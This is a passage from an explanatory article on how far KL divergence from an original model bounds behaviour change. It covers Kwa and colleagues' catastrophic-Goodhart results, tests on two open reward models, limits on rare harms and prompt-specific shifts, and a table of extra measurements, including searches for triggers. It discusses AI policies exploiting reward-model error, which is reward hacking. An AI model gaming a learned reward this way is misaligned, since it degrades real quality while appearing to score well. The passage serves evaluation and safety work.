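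The proof assumes that the original model's rewards have a finite average and a heavy tail, and that the reward depends only on the finished response. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. But it shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more concerned about training that caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a target.

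They also prove that if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

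This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but sampling can easily miss the rare responses that determine whether a tail is heavy. Both models are small by current standards. The independence condition probably fails, since other researchers had found that optimising a learned reward for too long lowers the true quality of responses. So a light tail doesn't guarantee that the penalty will work.

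Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the construction, but it can create a new error when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### What a small divergence still guarantees

These results are consistent with the bound of √(KL/2) on the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1, because the proof of catastrophic Goodhart assumes a reward with no upper limit. For the table's last row, the bound limits that change to about 0.012. The bound also holds for the reverse divergence.

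The bound also accounts for the build-up of small changes if the divergence covers whole responses. In the programming example, the chain rule gives a divergence of 0.67 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the probability of an error can rise by at most 0.58. It actually rises by 0.54.

A small divergence rules out large average changes in meaning, as long as a score between 0 and 1 can represent those changes. But the divergence can be large even when the meaning stays the same, such as when a model uses "large" instead of "big".

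The guarantee holds only when tokens are chosen by the method for which the divergence was calculated. In the yes/no example, the probability of sampling "yes" falls by 0.10, the largest drop possible at 0.02 nats. If the model always outputs its top token instead, the probability that it outputs "yes" falls from 1 to 0. Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap in probability between the original model's top two tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, a change of top token therefore requires at least δ²/2 nats, where δ is that gap. This minimum is 0.005 nats for a gap of 0.1 and 0.125 nats for a gap of 0.5.

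Rare harms are a harder problem because the bound limits the absolute change in a probability, not the relative change. A forward divergence of 0.0001 nats allows the probability of a harmful response to rise from one in a million to about one in ten thousand. Over 100 million responses, the expected number of harmful ones would rise from 100 to about 10,000.

The bound also holds only for the mixture of prompts in the test. If the divergence is 10 nats on one prompt in a million and zero on the rest, the bound correctly implies that the average score hardly changes, but the response to that one prompt may be completely different.

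### What to measure as well

The table matches each problem with measurements that can help to reveal it.

| What the mean divergence can miss | Additional measurement |
|---|---|
| Whether different wording means the same thing | Scores for complete responses, or a divergence calculated after grouping equivalent answers |
| Near-ties between answers | The share of changed top tokens and the gap between the top two |
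| Whether changes help or harm | Separate counts of answers that became right and answers that became wrong |
| Large changes on rare prompts | The highest divergences for individual prompts, and a deliberate search for triggers |
| Inputs absent from the test text | Prompts similar to the training data, and separate tests for each kind of harm |
| Changes that build up | Complete sampled responses of realistic length |

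*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) also compares calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration matters if people or software act on the model's stated probabilities.

A single score for harmful behaviour can hide as much as a mean divergence can. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with their original models. The size and direction of the change in behaviour varied between models and between categories of misbehaviour, so an improvement in one category could offset a decline in another when they were combined into one score.

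Random testing is impractical for very rare failures. Even if no response fails, it takes about three million independent responses to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Searching for prompts that cause failures can find a problem with far fewer tests, but it doesn't show how often users would encounter it.
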